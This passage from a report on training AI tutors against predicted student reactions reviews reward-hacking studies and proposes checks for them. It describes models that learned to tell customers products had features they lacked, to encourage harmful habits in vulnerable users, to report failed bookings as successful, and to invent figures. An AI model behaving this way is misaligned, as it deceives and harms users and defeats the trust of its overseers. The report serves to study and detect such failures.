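| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Without the new problem (retested on the old one) | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% |

Macina and colleagues mark the results in the last row as unreliable because the tutor often used up its allowance on private reasoning. As a result, 27% of its messages reached the student empty, so they couldn't hand over anything, and 40% of its conversations were cut short. The 13% is therefore not evidence that hiding the messages makes handover worse.

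The other rows differ widely in handover but hardly at all in gain, the quantity that training raises. The 95% confidence interval for the full recipe's gain runs from 0.21 to 0.29, which includes the gain of every other version. For handover, the interval is 27% to 35% with the full recipe and 57% to 65% without the gates. Someone comparing only the gains would have had no good reason to prefer the full recipe, even though it handed over about half as often as the version without the gates.

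Tutors from other developers show the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of conversations and had a gain of 0.21. An untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 98% and had a gain of 0.19. A quarter of the Qwen model's conversations hit the length limit, which may have lowered its score.

Part of the reason is that the student improves without much help. Before training, 70% of the 4-billion-parameter tutor's messages reached the student empty, and the student still gained 0.10. Writing out an attempt at one problem probably helps Llama with the next. Macina and colleagues also conclude that this student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it.

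People may well differ from Llama in this respect. In the Turkish school trial, students who could get answers from a chatbot did better in practice and worse in the exam. No test can detect that kind of harm if it uses a simulated student that benefits equally from copying and from reasoning. The handover gate is therefore based on the designers' beliefs about human learners, since the simulated scores would have given them no reason to add it.

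The gates also left much of the handover in place. Training and testing used different models as judges, so some messages may have passed one and failed the other. The 27-billion-parameter tutor had less handover, in 9% of conversations, but that was also its rate before training. Its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The model of good teaching rated its messages above the human tutor's 89% of the time on MathDial, up from 82%, but on the Eedi dialogues with real students the figure fell from 84% to 82%.

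Macina and colleagues caution that their comparison of the four versions suggests which behaviour each part affects but doesn't prove that every part is necessary. They trained each version once, at one size, and tested one saved copy of it. Another run might have given different rates, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test problems. All the tutors also trained against the same frozen Llama student, so they may have adapted to its particular mistakes. Macina and colleagues recommend training with a variety of simulated students. Simulators built from real learners' records, like those of Yang and colleagues, might be good candidates.

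### Help that pays off later

The EDUARDO reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's habits give some idea of what it encourages. Macina and colleagues classified the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves in simulated continuations of 100 moments from real tutoring sessions. After training, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of its moves to 21.8%, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. This makes sense, because a student who justifies a step has to write it down, and only the student's own writing is visible in the test.

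The rate at which the tutor set independent work fell to 0.0%. Tutors set such work to withdraw support as a student improves, and its benefits appear over several problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem and ended with a test, so independent work used up turns without increasing the reward. Encouragement stayed at about 2%, since it didn't increase the reward either.

The natural response is to reward results that come later. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) gave their tutor +1 if a simulated student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 if not. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write 3,000 conversations about a single problem on average speed, playing both the tutor and the student. A language model then summarised each conversation as 25 numbers, which indicated, for example, whether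 the student had just asked a question or sounded positive. The tutor learned to use these numbers to choose one of four moves (instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question), and another model wrote the message.

Learning about four moves is much easier than learning about every possible sentence, and Nam and colleagues could train the tutor without specialised hardware. A closely related NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports 50% better long-term outcomes than prompting in simulations on GSM8K. But "long-term" means by the end of the conversation, and the student still only has to solve the tutored problem.

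The reward also shrinks with every turn. If it shrank by a tenth each time, the reward would be 0.59 for solving the problem on turn 5 and 0.21 for solving it on turn 15. A tutor that explains the method immediately can therefore score higher than one that lets the student struggle productively for ten turns. PEARL's penalty on long conversations could have a similar effect, although it is meant to discourage only unnecessary length.

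Later rewards are also harder to trace to particular messages. TutorRL gives every tutor message in a conversation the same credit, so if the student succeeds, useless messages become more likely along with helpful ones. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* addresses this by first training a model to estimate, at each turn, how well the whole conversation will turn out. It then uses that estimate as the reward for the single message, and proves that training on this reward approximately improves the outcome of the conversation.

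The main case could adopt this idea with few other changes. Suppose a predictor estimated the student's chance of later solving a new problem alone. With invented figures, "What is 10 times 50?" might score 0.95 for the next reply but 0.40 for the later problem, while a question about what price would double the profit might score 0.35 and 0.55. Using the later-problem scores, the same ranking and DPO steps would favour the harder question.

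To learn such estimates, the predictor would need many conversations that end in a test, preferably with real students, and its errors would probably be larger. Adak and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, while delayed rewards reflect student learning more closely but are noisier and depend more on the simulator.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

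A better target does not correct the predictor's mistakes. Developers often guard against these by combining the scores of several models trained for the same task, known as an ensemble. If one model overrates a message by chance, the others may not.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size to judge text. For each size, they started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and fine-tuned each one five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

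Combining five models helped. A larger reward model compared each method's chosen summaries with the starting model's own. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining won 90% of these comparisons, ensembles with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and single models won 85.3%. Five copies of LLMKT fine-tuned from the same Llama model would share their pretraining, so they would form the weaker kind of ensemble.

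An ensemble also allows pessimistic scoring, which lowers a message's score when the models score it differently. One version subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. Suppose five predictors give one tutor message 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and give another five scores between 0.58 and 0.62. The first has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.60, but after the subtraction it scores about 0.53, below the second's 0.59 or so. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between such formulas and the plain average, which usually did about as well as any of them.

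None of the formulas helped when the models made the same mistake. In the human preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training on an ensemble's scores, a chat model used lists in roughly half its answers. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble favoured these features, so disagreement between models could not reveal the problem.

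If five predictors all overrate short questions by 0.1, pessimistic scoring doesn't correct the error. It also can't help when the predictors are right but the question is too easy. It might even make matters worse, because predictors will probably agree more closely about 10 times 50 than about a question that requires some thought, so marking down disagreement would favour the easier question.

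*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proposes building pessimism into training by optimising for the lowest reward that any model in a plausible set would give. It also derives a version of DPO that does something similar. This protects against a bad message only if at least one model in the set scores it low.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observe that DPO treats what it learns from preference pairs as certain. They divide the pairs into parts and train a cautious DPO model on each. When the models are combined, the probability of an answer depends on the model that gives it the lowest probability. Suppose three models give one message probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02, and another 0.15, 0.14 and 0.16. The first message has the higher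 average, but its lowest probability is 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the second. Leaving aside a correction that puts the models on the same scale, the combined tutor would write the second message seven times as often.

The method improved on ordinary DPO in tests on four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is also mathematically guaranteed, with enough data, to produce a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well, whereas DPO may need data that cover every policy. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers with nothing carried over from one to another, which is far from how a language model works.

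The proof also assumes that the preferences come from the true reward, with some random error. In the main case, LLMKT and GPT-4o supplied the preferences. If Barla and colleagues' method divided the tutor's 9,662 pairs among three models, each would learn from about 3,200. The models would tend to disagree where LLMKT had ranked a few pairs wrongly by chance, and the combined tutor would be more cautious there. If LLMKT had consistently favoured short questions, all three models would have learned to ask them.

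## Evidence from models trained on the predicted reactions of other users

Nobody knows yet how a tutor trained on predicted answers affects real students. But developers have trained language models in much the same way on the predicted reactions of shoppers, voters and chatbot users, and in several cases they also measured real reactions or side effects. The most favourable case comes from advertising.

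### A weak predictor that raised real clicks

A Meta tool rewrites advertisers' text and lets them choose among the versions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the model behind it, AdLlama, to write text that people would click on. Their predictor learned from about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same image and target audience and differed only in their text, which people had written. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as better.

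LLMKT had no such comparisons to learn from. The ad predictor did, but it still picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time, partly because the labels were noisy. An ad text needed only 2,000 views to be included, and at a click rate of 3%, the difference in click rate between two texts with 2,000 views each has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score, with penalties for long text and for moving away from the starting model. The score rose reliably, but after a while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They therefore used a second predictor, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose among saved versions of the model.

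A ten-week trial in 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of 0.7% to 13% for that gain, so its size is quite uncertain.

A predictor that does little better than a coin toss on single pairs can therefore still help train a model that changes what real people do, probably because random errors largely cancel out over millions of comparisons. This is a good reason not to dismiss LLMKT for its weak predictions. However, the ad predictor learned from real people's clicks, whereas LLMKT learned from a simulated student's replies. Errors caused by any consistent difference between that student and real ones won't cancel out.

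Better wording may explain only part of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so Meta's delivery system, which shows the best-performing versions more often, had more to choose from. Advertisers also had to select each text before anyone saw it, whereas a tutor's messages go straight to the student.

The trial measured clicks by Facebook users, the same quantity the predictor had learned to predict. It therefore provides good evidence about prediction error but little about whether clicks were the right target. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a usable signal. They don't report whether purchases rose, or whether people who clicked found what the ad had promised. An exaggerated ad could get more clicks and waste more people's time.

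The equivalent result for a tutor would be a trial in which real students answered the next question correctly more often, but this would not show whether they had learned more.

### Hearts and watch time

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts, but none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts.

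The researchers then added the prediction to the chatbot's training, alongside learned scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the prediction had a small weight and 28% more when it had three times that weight. The helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. These scores are weaker evidence than the hearts because they came from other learned models rather than from users.

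The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and too much optimisation made it repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, so a farewell may predict a heart without improving the conversation. LLMKT could similarly overrate messages that tutors mostly send to students who are already close to the answer.

Developers can avoid the predictor's errors by training on recorded reactions, once they have enough of them. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a learned reward model with training on users' recorded behaviour in a live trial of a video recommender. The reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and the recorded behaviour raised it by 0.61%. However, people can watch for longer without being better off. Similarly, replacing LLMKT's predictions with students' actual next answers would still reward the tutor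 for asking easy questions.

Live trials of conversations have a further weakness because what users write depends on the model's earlier replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can therefore improve its results by leading users to send prompts it handles well. A tutor can do this more directly because it asks the questions.

### Judgements made before and after the outcome

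A reaction can also come too early to reflect how things turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* using a simulated shop, where a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. A large language model played the customer, talked to two chatbots and chose the one that had given better service. The researchers used these choices to train chatbots, in some cases by DPO.

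In one version, the customer chose straight after the conversations, and in the other, only after finding out whether the purchased product had the required feature. The true measure was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

After DPO on the immediate judgements, a Llama 2 chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true score was −0.51. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. After training with hindsight, the rating was 0.35 but the true score was 0.18. Online reinforcement learning on the immediate judgements lowered the true score further, to −0.71. This fits the idea that training on fixed candidates, as DPO did here, limits the damage, although it doesn't prevent it.

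Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each person had an imaginary shopping task with a set requirement.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

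People were about equally happy with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Students can similarly misjudge the help they get, as those using the chatbot without safeguards did in the Turkish school trial.

Hindsight helps because it replaces the customer's forecast with a simulated outcome. The forecast depends on what the chatbot has just told the customer, so the chatbot can raise it with a false promise. If the simulated outcome depends on the conversation only through what the customer chose to buy, a false promise can't improve it. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't exploit them. The simulation doesn't have to be very good, either. When a small model simulated the outcomes instead of a large one, the true score after reinforcement learning was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

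This protection would be much harder to give a tutor, because what a student learns depends on what the tutor says, whereas a television's having 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. A simulated student has to take the conversation into account, so the tutor can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Hiding the tutor's messages during the test, as Macina and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because the tutor has also influenced the student's replies. A simulated test after the dialogue is probably a better target than the next answer, but it doesn't offer the same protection as in the shop, whereas real students' test results would.

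Hindsight also reveals only some outcomes. In one example, a chatbot trained this way recommended a suitable dishwasher for $950 without mentioning that another suitable one cost $770. The customer found out that the dishwasher had the required adjustable racks but never learned about the cheaper one. Similarly, a student could do well on a test of the tutored skill even if they would have gained more from working on a different skill.

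### Invented details that win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, and looked for false claims in them. Llama 3.1 8B is also the starting point for LLMKT and the trained tutor. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who each picked one. The model then learned to imitate the more popular message. In the runs described below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

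The model had instructions to stay faithful to the source material, but the audience saw only the messages. GPT-4o measured harm by checking the pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for numbers that weren't in the source.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
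| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 to 27 flagged pitches out of 1,024. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49. For Llama's posts, the number fell.

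The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales again rose on average, but invented numbers in election statements did not. Training on an audience that can't check the facts can therefore encourage a model to make things up, but it doesn't always.

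An experiment with 38 people confirmed part of the simulation. They chose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated 55.9%. Simulated reactions can evidently match real ones well, at least for a choice between two short texts. But the participants couldn't check the claims either. They also didn't buy or use the products, so the experiment shows that the trained pitches were more appealing but not whether they led to better purchases.

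Students also have difficulty checking what a tutor tells them. A false statement that makes the next step look simple could raise the predicted chance of a correct reply. The rubric grade gives some protection in the main case, but a high enough prediction can outweigh a low grade.

### Harm to a small group of users

All these results are averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by language models, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations supplied the good examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth supplied the bad ones. After each round of training,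 the model held new conversations.

In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drinking. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

The model could tell gameable users from the others because its notes on each user's character described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the therapist. In another experiment, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, but the model still learned to encourage the users who liked red. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the model used the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with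 gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The way the researchers selected examples may have given this small group more influence. Only 6.25% of conversations could become good examples, so if the gameable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of those examples. Scarlatos and colleagues instead compared messages for the same student at the same point, so 2% of students would supply roughly 2% of the preference pairs. A tutor could still learn to treat those students differently if it could recognise them. For example, a student who keeps asking for the answer may reply correctly only when the tutor has almost given it away.

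Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others. In one setting where it backfired, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first learned to talk users out of booking instead. A judge that penalises a tutor for handing over solutions could similarly teach it to hand them over in ways the judge doesn't recognise.

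The measure of actual harm came mostly from GPT-4o-mini, and all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues deliberately told some of them to reward bad advice. Their experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are. The worst behaviour also applies less directly to a tutor trained on LLMKT's predictions, because flattering a student doesn't in itself produce a correct answer.

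The finding about averages applies better to the tutor. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. The rubric grades in the main case are more relevant than those tests because they cover the tutor's own messages. But if one student in fifty got messages that GPT-4o graded 4 out of 10, the tutor's average of 9.37 would fall by only about 0.1.

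## Checks that can reveal the divergence

A high average from LLMKT does not rule out any of these failures, so a tutor's developers need other evidence. In an afternoon, they can test whether LLMKT scores a message higher after an edit that only makes the question easier. Testing whether students can still use a skill a month later takes most of a school term and about 2,000 students.

The table lists the checks roughly in order from the easiest to run to the most decisive. LLMKT's predictions are wrong if students answer correctly less often than it predicts. If students answer correctly without learning, then correct answers are the wrong target for training the tutor.

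| Check | What it requires | Can it show a wrong prediction? | Can it show a wrong target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing messages | The predictor | Sometimes | It gives clues |
| Testing for known teaching effects | A predictor or simulator of learning | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Counting easy questions and handovers | The tutor's messages | No | It gives clues |
| Scoring with a second predictor | A predictor trained separately | Sometimes | No |
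| Testing under several student models | Several simulators | Sometimes | Only if one simulates later learning |
| Reusing old tutoring records | Records from real students | Yes, if the old tutor wrote similar messages | Only if the records include later tests |
| Asking human judges | Teachers' time | Weakly | Weakly |
| Collecting replies to the tutor's messages | A few hundred students | Yes | No |
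| Running a trial with a delayed test | About 2,000 students | Yes | Yes |

### Edits that change one thing

Developers can edit one thing in a tutor message and see how much the prediction changes. The student and the rest of the dialogue stay the same, so any difference comes from the edit.

Suppose the message says that half a dozen strawberries cost Chloe $25 and sell for $30, and asks for her profit on 50 dozen.

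| Edit | What an accurate prediction would do | Likely effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for 30 minus 25 | Rise | Unclear, since the step may be useful |
| Add that the answer is $500 | Rise to nearly 1 | Fall |
| Add "You're doing really well!" | Barely change | Barely change |
| Say the same thing in half the words | Barely change, unless the original was confusing | Barely change |
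| Give the cost wrongly as $35 | Fall | Fall |

If praise alone raises LLMKT's prediction by 0.1, LLMKT probably has a bias that training can exploit. A good predictor should, however, respond strongly to the first two edits. If giving away the answer raises the prediction by 0.35 and a clearer explanation raises it by 0.05, the predictor may be right both times, and developers learn how much more the target rewards giving away answers than explaining.

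LLMKT could score each edit twice, once with the original skill label and once with a label that fits the new question. The difference would show how much sharing labels between candidates distorts the scores.

Edits can't show whether real students would react as LLMKT does. Scarlatos and colleagues report no tests that use edits, but they released their code, so other researchers could run one.

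### Known teaching effects

Another test that takes little effort is to check whether a model reproduces effects already measured in students. In 2024, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill found that GPT-3.5's judgements of teaching materials matched two such effects. One was the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners learn more from studying worked solutions and more advanced students learn more from solving problems. The other was the advantage of varied examples.

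Both effects are in textbooks, so GPT-3.5 may have been recalling them, and recall is little evidence of how it would judge a new hint. Trials published after a model's training are a fairer test. For instance, a simulator of learning should reproduce the result of the Turkish school trial, in which the unguarded chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. The Llama student that Macina and colleagues used would probably fail this test, since it gained as much from copying a solution as from working one out.

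This test can't be used on LLMKT, which predicts only the next reply. An accurate predictor of next replies should score repetitive practice higher than spread-out practice, even though spread-out practice works better in the long run. If LLMKT passed a test of short-term effects, that would be a reason to trust its predictions, but also a reason to worry about using them as the training target for a tutor.

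### Counting what the tutor asks

The trained tutor's predicted score rose by 0.18. Its developers can sort the questions by difficulty to find out how much of the rise came from easier questions.

One simple measure is whether someone who hasn't seen the problem or the dialogue can answer the tutor's question. They could divide 50 by 2 without that context, but they would need to know what Chloe paid to answer "So what is her profit?" A small language model could sort all 3,101 test messages this way.

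Suppose LLMKT gives easy questions an average of 0.8 and harder ones 0.4, both before and after training (invented figures). If the share of easy questions rises from 20% to 65%, the overall average rises from 0.48 to 0.66, even though the tutor is no better at asking either kind. If the averages within each group had risen instead, better hints would be a more likely explanation.

Evaluators need to count handovers and teaching moves over whole dialogues, using the same definitions and the same judge for every tutor. EDUARDO's developers had to count moves to notice that their tutor had stopped setting independent work.

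A count of easy questions doesn't show whether the student needed them. It helps to also count how often the tutor asks for a step the student has just done correctly, because those questions are harder to justify as support.

### A second predictor and the distance moved

LLMKT both ranked the training pairs and scored the finished tutor. A second predictor not used in training would give a fairer test, provided it differs from LLMKT as much as possible. A predictor built on another language model and trained on real students' replies would have much less in common with LLMKT than a copy trained on half of MathDial, which would share its base model, its simulated students and GPT-4o's labelling mistakes.

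Suppose LLMKT's average rises by 0.18 and the second predictor's by 0.05. Most of the rise may be specific to LLMKT, or the second predictor may hardly respond to what the tutor writes. The edits described above can help distinguish these explanations. If the second predictor responds sensibly to a clearer hint and a false statement, the first explanation is more likely, and the tutor has probably improved less than LLMKT's average suggests.

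Comparing the two scores throughout training is more informative than comparing them once. The developers would save the tutor every ten updates or so, score each version with both predictors, and plot the scores against the KL divergence from the reference model. They can estimate the divergence by sampling $n$ messages $t_i$ from the trained tutor and averaging

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(t_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_i\mid x_i)}.$$

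This takes little computation when both models are open, as they are here, but the messages have to be random samples. In their tests, Scarlatos and colleagues had the tutor choose the most likely next word each time, and messages written that way would give a misleading estimate.

If LLMKT's score keeps climbing while the second predictor's score levels off or falls, training has probably gone too far. The developers could then return to the version that the second predictor scored highest, much as Meta's researchers did with their advertising model. But this makes the second predictor part of the training, so a fair final score has to come from a measure that wasn't used to train or choose the model. Because both predictors predict next answers, they will also both give high scores to a question that is too easy.

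### Several student models at once

Before language models, researchers who trained software to choose the next exercise had the same problem. They fitted a model of how students learn, found the teaching policy that did best under that model, and then often used the same model to estimate how well the policy would work. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, pointed out that this can overestimate a new policy's performance, and proposed simulating every policy under several different student models. The results go in a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy that does best in every column is more likely to work than one that does best only under the model it was trained on.

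Their experience with a fractions tutor shows the value and limits of the method. In a first experiment, they compared five ways of choosing among the tutor's activities and found no significant difference, although a single student model had predicted a difference. They developed the matrix partly in response, and used it to choose a policy for a second experiment. This policy gave pupils the quickest activities first and skipped any whose skills they seemed to have mastered. The student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted at least one point.

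In a later trial with 220 pupils aged about 9 to 11, those taught with the new policy averaged 7.97 on the test, and those taught with the ordinary sequence averaged 8.12.

Looking back, they found two likely reasons. The pupils were quite different from those in the earlier records. The models also took the time for each activity from those records, in which pupils usually did the quick activities after many others. Pupils who did the same activities at the start took much longer. All the models assumed that an activity would take the same time wherever it came in the sequence, so their agreement could not reveal the error.

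A matrix for the trained tutor could have rows for the distilled model, GPT-4o and the tutor after DPO. Its columns could include LLMKT, a predictor trained on real students' replies, and a simulated student who has to solve a new problem alone. Only the simulated student could reveal that the training target was wrong. A tutor that ranked first under LLMKT but last with the simulated student would need more work before it was worth testing in a school. One that ranked first in every column would be worth testing, though the fractions tutor is a reason not to expect too much.

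### Old records and new messages

Records of real tutoring contain what students actually replied, but only to the messages that the old tutor sent. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different tutor would have done. The simplest version, importance sampling, gives more weight to messages that the new tutor would send more often:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(t_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(t_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

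Here $r_i$ is 1 if the student's reply was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

Suppose the old tutor chose at random between two responses, writing "try again" 80 times in 100 and giving a hint the other 20 times. Students replied correctly after 28 of the "try again" messages and 12 of the hints. The new tutor would reverse the proportions, so each "try again" gets a weight of 0.25 and each hint a weight of 4. The estimated share of correct replies under the new tutor is then (28 × 0.25 + 12 × 4)/100, or 0.55. This estimate requires neither a predictor nor any students using the new tutor. However, it is less precise because the 20 hints carry most of the weight, making the 100 records about as informative as 31 equally weighted ones.

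The method has worked with real students. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used old records of a fractions game to choose among policies for ordering its content. When tested with 2,000 students, the best policies improved the study's measure of achievement by 32% compared with random and expert-designed orders. However, the aim was to get players through more levels, which isn't the same as teaching them more about fractions.

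Unlike a game with a limited number of levels to choose from, a tutor can write any sentence. Suppose the new tutor is 20% less likely than the old one to write each word of a recorded message. Over 40 words the weight falls to $0.8^{40}$, or about one in 7,500, and the record hardly counts. A few messages that the new tutor is much more likely to write then determine the estimate. If the new tutor writes things that the old one never wrote, the records contain no information about them. Weights also multiply over a conversation, so ten messages with a weight of 4 each give a combined weight of about a million.

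So this check weakens as training moves the tutor away from the old one, which is when developers most need it. MathDial is also harder to use because nobody knows how likely its human tutors were to write any particular message. Statisticians can combine a predictor with the records to get an estimate that is good if either the predictor or the recorded probabilities are accurate, but developers can't rely on either being accurate with the trained tutor.

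Developers can avoid much of this problem by choosing messages at random when they collect the records. If a working tutor writes four acceptable candidates and sends one at random, the developers know that each had a one-in-four chance of being sent. A rule such as "send the candidate LLMKT scores highest" will therefore match the random choice about a quarter of the time. Out of 4,000 replies, about 1,000 would follow a message the rule would also have sent, and the developers could use those to estimate how often students would reply correctly under the rule. Random choice also keeps tutors from saving certain messages for certain students.

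### What two annotators can settle

Asking people which message would work best avoids the predictor's errors, but people may not know the answer. Scarlatos and colleagues had two university students rank messages without knowing which tutor had written each one. The students judged five consecutive turns from each of ten dialogues. They gave rankings instead of probabilities because the researchers thought people would find probabilities harder.

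The trained tutor had a better mean rank than GPT-4o (1.75 against 2.13), and the difference was statistically significant. This can be true even though the two annotators agreed very little with each other (a tau of 0.06) or with LLMKT (0.08).

A mean rank of 1.75 out of three means that the annotators put the trained tutor ahead in 62.5% of its pairwise comparisons. If each annotator had that mild preference for its messages and otherwise ranked at random, they would agree on the order of about 52% of pairs, giving a tau of about 0.04. The observed tau is barely higher. The evaluation therefore supports the conclusion that the annotators generally expected the trained tutor's messages to do better, but it gives almost no evidence that they could tell which message would suit a particular student at a particular moment.

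Even the general preference is less certain than it appears from the significance test. If the 100 rankings were independent, chance would produce a mean as low as 1.75 about once in a thousand evaluations. But each annotator ranked five consecutive turns from the same conversation, with the same student making much the same mistake. If each annotator's five rankings counted as only one, a mean this low could easily occur by chance. The strength of the evidence is probably somewhere between these two cases.

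These judges are so inconsistent that even a perfect predictor might reach a tau of only about 0.2 with them, so we can't tell from LLMKT's 0.08 whether its rankings are right.

The annotators agreed a little more about teaching quality. Their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with each other and an average correlation of 0.27 with GPT-4o's. They gave the trained tutor 8.55, GPT-4o 8.07 and the human tutors 7.36. Averaging scores from more annotators would improve reliability, to about 0.64 (where 1 is perfect) for ten annotators who agreed with one another as well as these two did.

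Greater agreement among the people judging a tutor's messages wouldn't make them right, since ten people can share the mistaken belief that a short, clear question must help. One way to test the judges is to have them first predict students' replies to messages for which the real reply is on record. Anyone who can't do this better than chance shouldn't judge new messages.

### Replies to the tutor's own messages

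Showing the trained tutor's messages to students and counting correct replies would directly check LLMKT's prediction of 0.65. The first test could use the simulated student from MathDial. If that student answered only half of the messages correctly, LLMKT's prediction would be too high even for the kind of student it had learned from.

About 350 replies from different real students would be enough to estimate the true average rate of correct answers to within roughly five percentage points. Grouping those replies by LLMKT's predicted chance of a correct answer then tests its calibration. Students should correctly answer about 80% of the messages that LLMKT gives a chance of about 0.8.

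Training a tutor also requires a predictor that can rank messages, and one that gave 0.65 to every message could be perfectly calibrated without ranking any of them. To test the ranking, the software would randomly show a student either LLMKT's higher-ranked or its lower-ranked candidate. If their predicted chances differ by 0.2 and LLMKT is right, 100 replies to each would reveal the difference four times in five. If the real difference is only 0.04, as in the earlier example of candidates of similar quality, detecting it that often would take about 2,450 replies to each.

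A simulated student makes this much easier, since the software can reset it to the same moment and have it respond to all four candidates many times. Meta's researchers measured how often their advertising predictor picked the better of two texts, but nobody has done the same for LLMKT.

### What happened in classrooms

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) describes a reading app for German primary schools that closely resembles a tutor trained on next answers. In the app, a cartoon owl learned to respond to children's mistakes with a comment, a hint or the solution. Its reward depended on whether the child's next answer was correct, scaled by how accurate the child had been in that game. The owl learned first from the records of 144 children and kept learning during the trial.

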